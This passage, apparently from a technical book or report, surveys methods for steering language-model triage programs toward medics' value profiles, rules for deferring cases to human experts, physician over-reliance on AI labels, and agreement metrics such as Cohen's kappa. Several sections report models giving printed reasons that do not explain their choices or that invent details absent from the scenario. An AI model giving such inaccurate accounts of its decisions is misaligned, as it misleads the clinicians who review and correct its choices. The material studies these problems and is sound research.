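Suppose the target is low fairness, and a comrade and a stranger have similar wounds. Under the low-fairness prompt, the model picks the comrade twice and the stranger three times, so an ordinary vote would favor the stranger. Under the high-fairness prompt, it picks the stranger all five times. Subtracting the high-fairness votes from the low-fairness votes gives the comrade 2 − 0 = 2 and the stranger 3 − 5 = −2, so the program treats the comrade first. The subtraction cancels any preference for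 the stranger that the model has under both prompts, but it also means that one changed answer, which might be due to chance, can decide the case.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices for high and low targets.

| Model | No target | Prompt | Prompt and weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
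| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

These models are very old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The improvement came from the opposite prompt, since asking Llama 2 13B five times with the target prompt alone was no better than asking once.

*ALIGN* tested the prompts, without the weighted votes, on somewhat newer models. Average accuracy was 66% for Llama 3.1 8B, 75% for Mistral 7B and 74% for Llama 3.3 70B, so the largest of the three was not the most accurate. Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, did best, at 81% and 83% for two versions, but scored only 50% on fairness. A program that ignored the target would also score 50%, because the same answer is right for one setting and wrong for the other. Some of these percentages are based on very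 few cases. Protocol focus has three scenarios with two targets each, so a score of 83% there means five correct choices out of six.

Prompts can also make a model less accurate. In a separate test on opinion surveys, telling Llama 3.3 70B to answer as someone earning $100,000 or more cut its accuracy from 70% to 56%.

### Scoring the options and choosing separately

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, stopped asking the language model to choose. Their program works in four steps:

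1. For each attribute in the target, a prompt defines the attribute and gives five similar cases that already have scores.
2. The model scores all the options together from 0 to 100, writing a sentence of reasoning before each score.
3. The program can repeat this five times and average the scores, which it then divides by 100.
4. It calculates how far each option is from the target and picks the nearest.

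If *s*ₖ is an option's score on attribute *k* and *t*ₖ is the target, the distance is

√Σ(*s*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²

Suppose one medic's target is 0.2 for affiliation focus and 0.8 for merit focus. Option A scores (0.1, 0.6), so its distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Option B scores (0.5, 0.9), so its distance is √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32. The program chooses A, the closer option. It can reuse the same scores for a second medic, whose target is (0.6, 0.9). The distances are then 0.58 for A and 0.10 for B, so the program chooses B.

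This design weakens the default because the model is never given the target. If it were told to be unfair, it would have to recommend something that its training discourages. When it is asked only for scores, it can label favouring a friend as unfair even if it would never recommend doing so.

The default can still distort the scores. An equal error in every option's score, like level noise in a medic's ratings, does not change which option is picked when there is one attribute and the target is 0 or 1, but it can when the target is in between. If the correct scores are 0.3 and 0.6 and the target is 0.5, the second option is nearer. If the model scores both options 0.2 too high, the scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and the program picks the first.

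Adams and colleagues tested the method on two public, non-medical datasets. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains Reddit questions with chatbot replies, which they scored on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity using crowdworkers' annotations. HelpSteer2 contains replies that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The test sets had 336 and 500 questions, and a choice counted as correct if the chosen reply's human labels were the closest to the target.

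They compared the scoring method to prompts, Kaleido and two programs that ignore the target: an ordinary language model and a reward model, which predicts what people in general will like. Averaged over all targets, those two programs did about as well as guessing, which scores roughly 50%. Prompts and Kaleido were somewhat better, and scoring was the most accurate.

| Dataset | Model | Prompt | Scoring and distance |
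|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

On the moral questions, even the better method was wrong about two times in five, and using a model more than 20 times as large hardly helped. Some of the errors may come from the labels, which are based on only three annotations per reply. The targets were also partly random, so some may combine qualities nobody would ask for together, such as high correctness and low helpfulness.

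Scoring worked about equally well for high and low targets, while prompts worked less well for low targets, towards which the models had little natural tendency. Adding examples to the prompts made little difference, so the five example cases don't explain scoring's advantage. Both methods did worse as the number of attributes grew, but scoring still did better than guessing when the target included all five HelpSteer2 attributes, while prompts did not.

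Scoring is slow because the model answers a separate prompt for each attribute. On one graphics processor, the small Llama model took 131 seconds per moral question, compared with 8 seconds for a prompt. Faster hardware would help, and saved scores make it quick to change the target. But every new casualty needs new scores, and a medic may not have two minutes to wait.

### The method in battlefield triage

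In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues applied the method to In the Moment's scenarios. The attributes were moral judgement, in-group bias and two concerning the quality and number of lives saved. The method raised the average alignment score by 31% over a baseline that ignored the target, and did better than the baseline on most individual targets.

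In one scenario, the rules of engagement tell the medic not to favor American or non-American casualties. A soldier from the medic's unit has internal injuries, and an enemy has a severe thigh wound. The baseline program cites the rules and treats the enemy. The aligned program, with a target of 90 out of 100 for in-group bias, treats the comrade. Internal injuries might justify that choice, but the program's stated reason is that the comrade has "closer group affiliation", which fits its target and ignores the rule. Choosing by distance from a target, like choosing by a weighted sum, doesn't let a rule exclude an option outright, so the developer has to apply such rules first.

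In the same scenario, a moderate target can still produce one-sided choices. Treating the comrade has a label of 100 for in-group bias and treating the enemy has a label of 10. With a target of 60, treating the comrade is 40 away and treating the enemy is 50 away, so the program picks the comrade in every such case. A medic might have scored 60 by favouring comrades in some cases and enemies in others. The program would match that medic's average only if other kinds of case happened to balance these out.

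### Attributes that overlap

Suppose a target combines high merit focus with low affiliation focus, (0.9, 0.1), and the thief's victim is a comrade. Treating the victim first scores (1, 1), and treating the thief first scores (0, 0). Both are 0.91 from the target, so a tiny error in the scores decides who gets treated first. The medic may have a firm view about which attribute matters more, but the target doesn't include it. Counting merit twice as heavily would favour the victim. Adams and colleagues leave such weights to future work. Weights would also help when two attributes nearly always rise and fall together, because the unweighted distance double-counts what they share.

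Overlap between attributes makes it harder to tell whether steering has worked. In one of the 62 triage scenarios, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded robber and then learns that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Transporting the robber counts as high continuing care, but a medic who thinks guilt is irrelevant would also keep him in the ambulance. Llama 2 13B, set to high continuing care, chose the robber and gave both reasons, so its correct answer doesn't show which attribute it followed.

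An attribute can also have two meanings. In another scenario, a medic can treat six casualties jointly with an inexperienced colleague, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or treat three well and leave three to the colleague. Splitting them is labelled high risk aversion. If everyone has a 50% chance under joint treatment, and splitting gives three casualties an 80% chance and the other three 20%, three people survive on average either way. The variance in the number of survivors is 1.5 for joint treatment and 0.96 for splitting, so splitting is safer by that measure, but the three casualties left with the colleague might reasonably call it riskier. A developer should check that the medics who supply the target understand an attribute the same way as whoever labelled the cases.

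### Retrieving and adapting past decisions

*Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, by Rauch, Addison and colleagues on Parallax's team, instead describes a program based on case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding similar old ones and adapting their solutions. Suppose Hall once had only one tourniquet and used it on a leg wound instead of an arm wound. If similar casualties arrive when there are two tourniquets, the program can retrieve that decision and adapt it to treat both wounds.

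Other tools analyse the new case and the old ones. One simulates many possible futures to estimate the risks of each action. Another applies rules of thumb, and a third uses earlier episodes to estimate facts the medic can't observe. The results count for or against each option, with weights that depend on the situation. To match a particular medic, the program infers which mixture of these analyses best explains the medic's past decisions.

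The program's justification lists the factors and weights it compared, so a reader can see what would have to change to reverse the choice. The design shares some of imitation's weaknesses, though, because it has little to retrieve when a case is unlike any on record. Someone also has to define similarity. If the program ignores blame when it compares cases, it could answer a question about Price and the thief with a case in which nobody was at fault. Rauch and colleagues give no performance figures, so we can't tell whether this design follows a target better than scoring does.

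### Steering that only partly works

In *DecisionFlow*, another project funded through In the Moment, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the default remains after steering. They found frequent errors in the original 62 scenarios, so they revised them and expanded the set to 200. Their method has a language model list the facts relevant to each option, weight them according to the target, discard those with low weights and choose the option with the highest total.

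| GPT-4o | High targets | Low targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 85.5% | 14.5% | 71 points |
| Prompt | 88.0% | 22.0% | 66 points |
| *DecisionFlow* | 90.5% | 68.0% | 22.5 points |

The prompt barely changed GPT-4o's choices, most of which were already high, so a developer who looked only at high targets would wrongly think it worked well. Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy on low targets to just under 50%. *DecisionFlow* did much better but still left a large gap between high and low targets. Without a target, the gap was 22 points for a model with 7 billion parameters, 64 for a related 14-billion-parameter model and 71 for GPT-4o, so more capable models may be harder to steer away from their defaults. Similarly, some models barely responded when Yamin and colleagues stated a cost ratio.

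A hospital might welcome a model that resists an instruction to be unfair. But the same resistance could stop the model from following a medic who has good reasons to take risks or depart from protocol. This resistance is also a poor safeguard, since a better steering method would remove it.

The remaining errors came from several steps. Three people checked 80 of *DecisionFlow*'s cases and found that weighting and discarding facts was the least reliable step. In one case, the model failed to record that a patient was already prepared for surgery, the fact that mattered for continuing care. In another, it correctly calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 for two strategies but chose the one with 1.17, an error that using an ordinary program to compare the totals would prevent.

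### Reasons that do not explain the choice

Steerable programs usually print a reason with each decision, but even a fluent reason may not explain how the program reached it. With the weighted votes, the program displayed the reasoning from one randomly chosen answer that had picked the winning option. In the example of the comrade and the stranger, a medic would read a confident case for treating the comrade, but wouldn't learn that the model had picked the stranger three times out of five under the same prompt, or that the comrade won only because of the subtraction.

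The printed reason may also include details that aren't in the scenario. When Llama 2 13B chose to split the six casualties, it wrote that this would let it focus on the most critical patients, but the scenario doesn't describe how badly any of them is hurt.

Chen and colleagues criticise language models for constructing explanations after the fact. Their own method reduces this problem by recording the facts and weights, but the model still writes the final explanation after the decision is made. The table of weights is therefore better evidence of how the decision was made than the written explanation is.

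Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) presents separating evaluation from decision-making as a way to give people reasoning they can review and challenge. The scores and distances at least let a medic find the step they dispute. If the program gave an option 0.9 for merit focus and the medic thinks it deserves 0.4, they can change the score and see whether the choice changes. The sentence explaining the score may still misdescribe how the model arrived at 0.9.

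### Steering to real medics

A decision-maker that follows invented targets might still fail to match a real person, whose attributes may combine in ways the developer never tried. McVay and colleagues tested In the Moment's aligned programs on four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety (how much medics prioritize their own safety under threat) and search or stay (whether they look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have). The aligned programs matched their targets significantly better than the baseline did on each attribute, on several invented combinations of two attributes, such as affiliation with merit, and on four-attribute targets taken from real participants.

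The advantage appeared with different underlying language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. It was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores, which suggests that steering can move a program far enough to cover the differences between medics. These results are the most relevant so far because they concern triage and real people's profiles, but they do not show whether medics trust the resulting programs.

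A significant advantage over the baseline doesn't mean that the match was close, and a baseline that ignores the target is easy to beat. A more demanding test would set the same program to Hall's profile and then to Price's, and compare both versions with Hall's own answers. Suppose the baseline agrees with Hall on 60% of cases, the version set to Hall on 80%, and the version set to Price on 79%. The gain over the baseline would then show that the program had learned to decide like a medic, but not like Hall in particular. Cases on which Hall and Price disagree would show any difference between the two versions most clearly, so the developer should collect enough of them before building anything.

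## Deciding which cases to hand back to people

Even a program that follows its alignment target closely will meet cases that a person would handle better. Deferral helps only if the program hands back the right ones. The basic rule compares expected losses:

defer when *L*(program) > *L*(human) + *c*

Here *L* is the expected loss from a decision and *c* is the loss from asking an expert, including the expert's time and any harm from the delay.

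Suppose a missed emergency counts as a loss of 5 and an unnecessary referral as a loss of 1. The program estimates each patient's chance of an emergency and refers the patient or not, whichever has the lower expected loss. A doctor who examines the same patients would catch 90% of the emergencies and wrongly refer 20% of the other patients, and asking the doctor adds a loss of 0.2.

| Chance of an emergency | Program's choice and expected loss | Doctor's expected loss | Doctor's loss plus cost of asking | Who decides |
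|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stay at home, 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | Program |
| 30% | Refer, 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.49 | Doctor |
| 90% | Refer, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 | Program |

For the middle patient, the doctor's loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 for missed emergencies plus 0.7 × 0.2 for unnecessary referrals, or 0.29. The program keeps the other two patients because its predictions for them are nearly certain, and the doctor's occasional mistakes would cause more loss than its own.

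The cost ratio also affects which cases the program hands back. At a ratio of 1, keeping the middle patient at home has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.37 for asking the doctor. The program would therefore keep that patient at home and decide all three cases itself.

### Training the program and the deferral rule together

To apply the rule, the program has to know how good the doctor is with each kind of patient. A developer could train one program to diagnose and another to predict when the doctor will be right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced a way of training both together that many later methods build on. Each training case needs the right answer and the expert's answer. The program scores every possible answer plus one extra option, "defer", and a standard formula turns the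 scores into shares that add up to 1. Training then minimises

−ln(share of the right answer) − *m* ln(share of "defer")

where *m* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. When the expert was wrong, the program can reduce its loss only by favouring the right answer. When the expert was right, favouring "defer" reduces the loss too.

With enough data and a flexible enough program, the share of each answer approaches its probability divided by 1 + *e*, where *e* is the probability that the expert is right. The share of "defer" approaches *e*/(1 + *e*). Suppose the best diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. The shares are 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47, so the program defers. This version treats all errors as equally bad and adds no penalty for asking the expert, but the method can include other penalties.

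Joint training helps most when the program can't learn everything, because the program can then concentrate on the cases that the expert handles less well. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the others. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system got 70% of new images right, compared with 62% for the separately trained system.

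Combining a program with an even-handed expert can produce more biased decisions than the program makes alone. Mozannar and Sontag also tested a program that flags offensive tweets. On its own, it wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap for a simulated expert was 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points, and joint training did not do significantly better. A hospital should therefore check the combined system's errors for each group of patients, even if it has already checked the program and the staff separately.

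### Choosing which expert to ask

With several experts, the ideal rule is to find the one most likely to be right about the case, and to defer if that expert is more likely to be right than the program. In practice, adding an expert can make such a system worse, although in principle it never should, since the program can always ignore the newcomer. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an image classifier a growing number of simulated experts on dogs, each best at a different five breeds, and the accuracy of the whole system fell.

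The usual training method gives every expert a separate "defer" option, and these options take up a larger share of the total as experts are added. Suppose the right diagnosis has a probability of 70% and the runner-up has 20%. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the two diagnoses get 39% and 11% of the total. With ten such experts, they get 8% and 2%, so the program has more trouble learning which diagnosis is better. For each training case, Liu and colleagues instead count only the expert whom the program currently rates highest among those who answered correctly.

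Staff also come and go, and a rule trained on particular experts needs retraining when they do. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, present a method that avoids this by not training a deferral rule at all. It adds three steps to an existing classifier:

1. Using cases with known answers, it sets a cut-off on the classifier's probabilities so that the answers above it include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. This technique is called conformal prediction.
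2. For a new case, it lists the answers above the cut-off. If there is only one, the program gives that answer.
3. If there are several, it checks how often each expert was right in past cases involving only those answers, and asks the expert with the best record.

Suppose the list for a skin lesion contains melanoma and a harmless mole. The method would choose a specialist who gets 90% of such cases right over a generalist who gets 70% right, even though the generalist is more accurate across all skin diseases.

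The researchers compared the method with four versions of learning to defer on two sets of images, using three classifiers for each set. One set contained everyday photographs that 2,571 people had labelled with an average accuracy of 95%. The other contained 10,000 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. It didn't include individual experts' answers, so the researchers simulated nine experts, whose accuracy ranged from 14% (no better than guessing) to 80%.

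| Images | Labels needed per expert, new method | Labels needed per expert, learning to defer | Accuracy of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 1,500 | 50,000 | Comparable |
| Skin lesions | 840 | 8,000 | Better than all four rivals with two of the three classifiers |

When labels were scarce, the method outperformed learning to defer with only 8.7% as many labels and about a hundredth of the training time. For the photographs, Bary and colleagues also identified amounts of data at which learning to defer becomes preferable.

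The skin results are weak evidence about real dermatologists because simulated experts make mistakes in whatever pattern the researchers choose. The method can also overrate experts, because it scores them only on past cases in which both the right answer and the expert's answer are on the list. If a doctor saw 100 melanomas and moles, called 50 of them something else, and got 45 of the remaining 50 right, the method would score that doctor at 90%, although the doctor was right only 45% of the time.

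Making experts choose from the listed answers would reduce this problem. Paat and Shen do this in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) and combine the answers of several chosen experts, typically by majority vote. But their program uses every expert's initial answer to choose among them, so it saves the experts little time.

A program can also learn to adapt to experts who were not in its training data. The program in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses a few past cases, each with the right answer and the new expert's answer, to predict where that expert will be right. With ten simulated experts, its performance rapidly approached that of a program trained on complete records as the number of labelled examples from each expert grew from as few as 20.

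### Limits on experts' time

Most of these methods assume that an expert is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. Their program counts the cases it has sent to an expert and handles more of the hard cases itself as the expert tires. The operator can also set upper and lower limits on the expert's workload. The program was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, but the tests simulated fatigue with a formula in which an expert's accuracy rises briefly and then falls with each case the program sends. The formula leaves out the fatigue that real doctors get from other work.

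Asking also costs more when other cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the effect on the queue in the cost of asking. If the expert finishes one case per round, each waiting case costs *w* per round and no new cases arrive, clearing a queue of *n* cases costs *wn*(*n* + 1)/2, so the first case adds *w* and the fifth adds 5*w*. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and waiting is the only cost of asking. If three others were waiting, the program would hand back the patient with a 30% chance of an emergency, at a total cost of 0.69. If four were waiting, the total would rise to 0.79, so the program would decide alone.

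Saketos and colleagues' program also has to learn how reliable its answers are while it works, but it receives the right answer only for cases it hands back. If it wrongly treats one kind of case as safe, it stops handing those cases back and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. It therefore starts with pessimistic estimates of its reliability and hands back more cases at first. A hospital could add protection by having experts review a random sample of the cases the program decided alone.

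### When the experts hold different values

All these methods send a case to whoever is most likely to give the right answer. The thief case has no right answer, so neither Hall nor Price can be more likely than the other to give it, and choosing Hall means choosing to treat the thief first.

A developer who overlooks this could settle the matter by accident. Suppose six of ten medics would treat the thief first, and the developer labels that answer correct. The program will learn that Hall is always right about such cases and Price always wrong, so it will hand all of these cases to Hall. The records will show that a human decided every case, although the label had already determined the outcome.

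For contested decisions, a developer can make predicted disagreement the reason to defer. Such a rule could use the value profiles that the developer has already estimated:

1. Keep a separate value profile for each expert on the panel.
2. For each new case, predict which option each expert would choose and how much the choice would matter to them.
3. Let the program decide if the predicted share of dissenters is below a limit that the hospital has set.
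4. Otherwise, send the case to a person whom the hospital's policy names, along with the predicted split and the reasons on each side.

The hospital should decide in advance who receives these cases. They could go to the patient when the decision mainly affects one person, and otherwise to a committee, or to a senior doctor chosen by rota so that Hall's and Price's views each prevail some of the time.

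The rule has to account for the stakes because some disagreements are trivial. Hall and Price might always disagree about which of two small cuts to clean first, but that isn't a good reason to interrupt a surgeon. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a related rule that selects the aspects of a case on which a human and the AI will probably disagree most, and refers those to the human. That rule doesn't factor in whether settling the disagreement would improve the final prediction.

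The developer also has to distinguish disagreement among the medics from uncertainty in the program's predictions. If the program predicts with certainty that five medics would treat the thief first and five wouldn't, the average prediction is 50%. The average is also 50% if the program can't predict what any of the ten would do. Asking the medics about the second kind of case would improve their profiles, and might show that they all agree.

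The workload depends on the limit. Suppose a department makes 200 triage decisions a day. The predicted share of dissenters is below 10% in 140 of them, between 10% and 30% in 40, and above 30% in 20. If each deferred case takes five minutes, experts spend five hours a day on them with a limit of 10%, and 1 hour 40 minutes with a limit of 30%. Asking three people about each case would triple both figures. With the higher limit, the program also makes 40 decisions a day that between one and three in ten experts would have opposed. In harder work, such as the dilemmas that divided the physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study, the program might hand back far more cases.

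If nobody is free to take a deferred case, the program still has to act, even though experts dispute what it should do. Deferral reduces the number of decisions that depend on the alignment target, but the hospital still has to choose a target.

### Testing whether people add information

Where a right answer does exist, handing back a case makes most sense if the human has information the program lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this. The researcher groups patients whom the program cannot tell apart, then checks whether doctors' decisions still predict the outcome within each group. If they do, the doctors are using information that no program of that kind has captured, such as how the patient looks.

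The researchers applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. An outcome counted as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. The table compares the doctors with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse.

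| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with adverse outcomes who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' low accuracy mostly reflects caution. Only about 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome, and the doctors sent almost none of those home.

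Grouping patients by all nine facts produced 669 groups, most of them too small to analyse. The researchers therefore looked for groups that no short decision tree could usefully divide further, and found seven. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within groups, so the doctors had noticed things that the score and the trees missed. But adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions for all patients did not significantly reduce the average error.

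The hospital can also use the groups to choose which patients to hand back to doctors. For each of the seven groups, it can admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the choice to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. The most cautious one that Alur and colleagues highlight automates only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients, by admitting them all. It matches the doctors' results exactly because they admitted all of those patients. Another policy leaves one group to the doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of patients with adverse outcomes and 53.6% of the other patients, while the doctors admitted 99.7% and 77.0%.

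Among 1,000 such patients, the bolder policy would send home about 10 more people who needed care and avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions. Leaving aside the doctors' time, it is better only if missing a patient who needs care is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Guidelines call for an algorithm to catch at least 99% of patients at risk, which would rule out the bolder policy. The researchers compared the policies on the same 724 patients, so the most attractive ones may look good partly by chance.

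Knowing that doctors have extra information doesn't reveal which patients it concerns. If nobody records a casualty's rasping breath, the program can't identify that case as one to hand back. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good deferral rule has to identify the cases in which the human is better, which is impossible when the human relies on information the system doesn't have. Alur and colleagues' groups are a practical compromise. The program hands back everyone in a group where doctors tend to help, including patients for whom they don't.

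### Why no simple formula is safe

A developer could also combine the doctor's probability with the program's instead of choosing between them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no can be less accurate than the worse of the two predictors. To avoid that risk, the rule must in effect always follow the same predictor, except when the other is completely certain. The proof assumes that both predictors are calibrated, so that of the patients to whom either one gives an 80% chance of illness, 80% are ill.

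An example with 100 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail:

| Patients | Predicted chance of illness | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Both say 80% | 40 |
| 40 | Both say 40% | 20 |
| 10 | Doctor says 80%, program says 40% | 0 |
| 10 | Doctor says 40%, program says 80% | 0 |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. The doctor gives an 80% chance of illness to 50 patients, of whom 40 are ill, and a 40% chance to the other 50, of whom 20 are ill. The same is true of the program. Each alone classifies 70 of the 100 patients correctly, but they disagree on 20. A rule that follows whichever is more confident classifies all 20 as ill, and is right about only 60 of the 100 patients. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result.

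The theorem rules out any guarantee for averaging, majority voting or following the more confident predictor, however well calibrated the predictors are, but it doesn't show that these rules usually fail. A developer with records of both sets of predictions and the outcomes would see that none of the 20 patients on whom the two disagreed was ill. Answering no for them would raise the total to 80. Learning to defer uses this kind of joint data, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Combining predictions can also work when the errors are independent, but Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally ensure this for a human and an algorithm.

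The exception for certainty suggests a simple arrangement in which the program decides and the doctor overrules only obvious mistakes, or the reverse. Being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee, because that figure may be wrong for the cases where the other predictor disagrees. Neither the theorem nor the remedy applies directly to contested decisions, because both depend on accuracy.

### Physicians who follow wrong recommendations

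People can overrule mistakes only if they notice them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. The instructions said that an AI had classified each patient's sensitivity to a new drug as high or low, and half the patients had each label. The physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

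The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In one experiment, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the other, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that worked (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
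| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The average physician withheld the drug that worked from 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, who would have benefited as much as the others. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of this AI's reliability made no significant difference to how they gave the drug.

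Physicians who followed the labels also saw less of the evidence against the labels. The average physician left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated in the first experiment and six or seven in the second, too few for a good comparison with the treated ones. The high ratings for the useless drug can't all be due to the AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. No group of physicians worked without labels, so the clearest sign of the AI's influence is the 20-point difference between the two ratings.

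Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the classification may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had no warning that the AI was untested. Doctors who know a disease well might notice such an error sooner.

A doctor can also agree with a wrong recommendation without relying on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who couldn't see the AI's diagnosis made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), a difference that could be due to chance. Much of what looks like over-reliance may therefore come from mistakes that people and programs share. If so, a second opinion from a doctor is a weaker check than it seems, even when the doctor ignores the program.

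A hospital can at least limit the program's influence by asking doctors for their own view before showing them its recommendation. This matters even more for contested decisions, because no later outcome will show Price that a recommendation to treat the thief first was wrong, whereas the physicians in the experiments could see who recovered. If Price sees the recommendation first and goes along with it, the developer may record that choice as Price's own judgement and use it to train the next version.

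## Measuring alignment without a right answer

A program will seem to agree with Price more often if Price has started to follow its recommendations. A single alignment score can hide both this and the kind of alignment the developer measured. A program might make the same choices as Hall, or weigh the considerations as Hall does. It might fall within the expert range, differing from the experts no more than they differ from one another. Or it might give each answer as often as the experts do.

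Suppose ten medics consider a series of cases like the thief's. Six of them, including Hall, always treat the thief first, and the other four, including Price, always treat the victim first. A program counts as within the expert range if it agrees with the medics at least as often as the least typical medic agrees with the other nine. Price agrees with three of the other nine, so the minimum is 33%.

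| Program | Hall's choices | Hall's value profile | Expert range | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats whoever is nearer, in cases where that is always the thief | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Has Hall's weights but underestimates the thief's wounds, so treats the victim first | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Has Price's weights | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Treats the thief first in six cases out of ten, chosen at random | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

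All four programs fall within the expert range. With two options and a panel this divided, even a program that always picks the minority's choice agrees with 40% of the medics, so the range does not rule out any program.

### Agreement with one person

The share of cases on which a program and Hall make the same choice can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If Hall evacuates 80% of casualties, a program that evacuates everyone will agree with Hall 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

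κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the program that evacuates everyone, chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. Suppose a better program evacuates 80% of casualties and matches Hall in 90% of cases. Two independent decision-makers who each evacuate 80% would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

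Hall's own inconsistency limits how high the score can go. In the earlier example, Hall departed from a settled policy at random 15% of the time, so a perfect model of that policy agreed with Hall on 85% of cases, and Hall's repeated answers agreed on about 75%. If Hall chooses the two options about equally often, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.70 and 0.49. Under these assumptions, the first kappa is always the square root of the second, so a developer can calculate the highest achievable kappa from how often Hall's repeated answers agree. A program with a kappa of 0.56 has reached 80% of that maximum.

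This calculation treats Hall as equally inconsistent on every case. The kidney surveys found that people were least consistent on the controversial cases, so the ceiling on those cases is probably lower. Easy cases can also account for most of a score. The three language models that Kohane compared with his own judgments had kappas of 0.22 to 0.34 on pairs of patients marked as easy, but only 0.01 to 0.11 on the hard pairs. A developer interested in contested decisions should report the hard cases separately.

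### Kohane's index of change

Kohane also wanted to measure how far an attempt at alignment moves a model. In 2024 he proposed the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (*C*after − *C*before) + *λ*(*P*after − *P*before)

*C* is the average kappa between the model and the clinician, and *P* is the average kappa between repeated runs of the same model. *λ* is the weight given to consistency between runs, which Kohane set to 1. He ran each model three times before and three times after each attempt to align it. In one attempt he showed the models 100 of his own decisions, and in another he told them to see first the patient who stood to gain more years of healthy life.

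| Model and attempt | Agreement with Kohane | Agreement between runs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown his decisions | 0.17 to 0.26 | −0.14 to 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced, shown his decisions | 0.23 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.01 | −0.34 |
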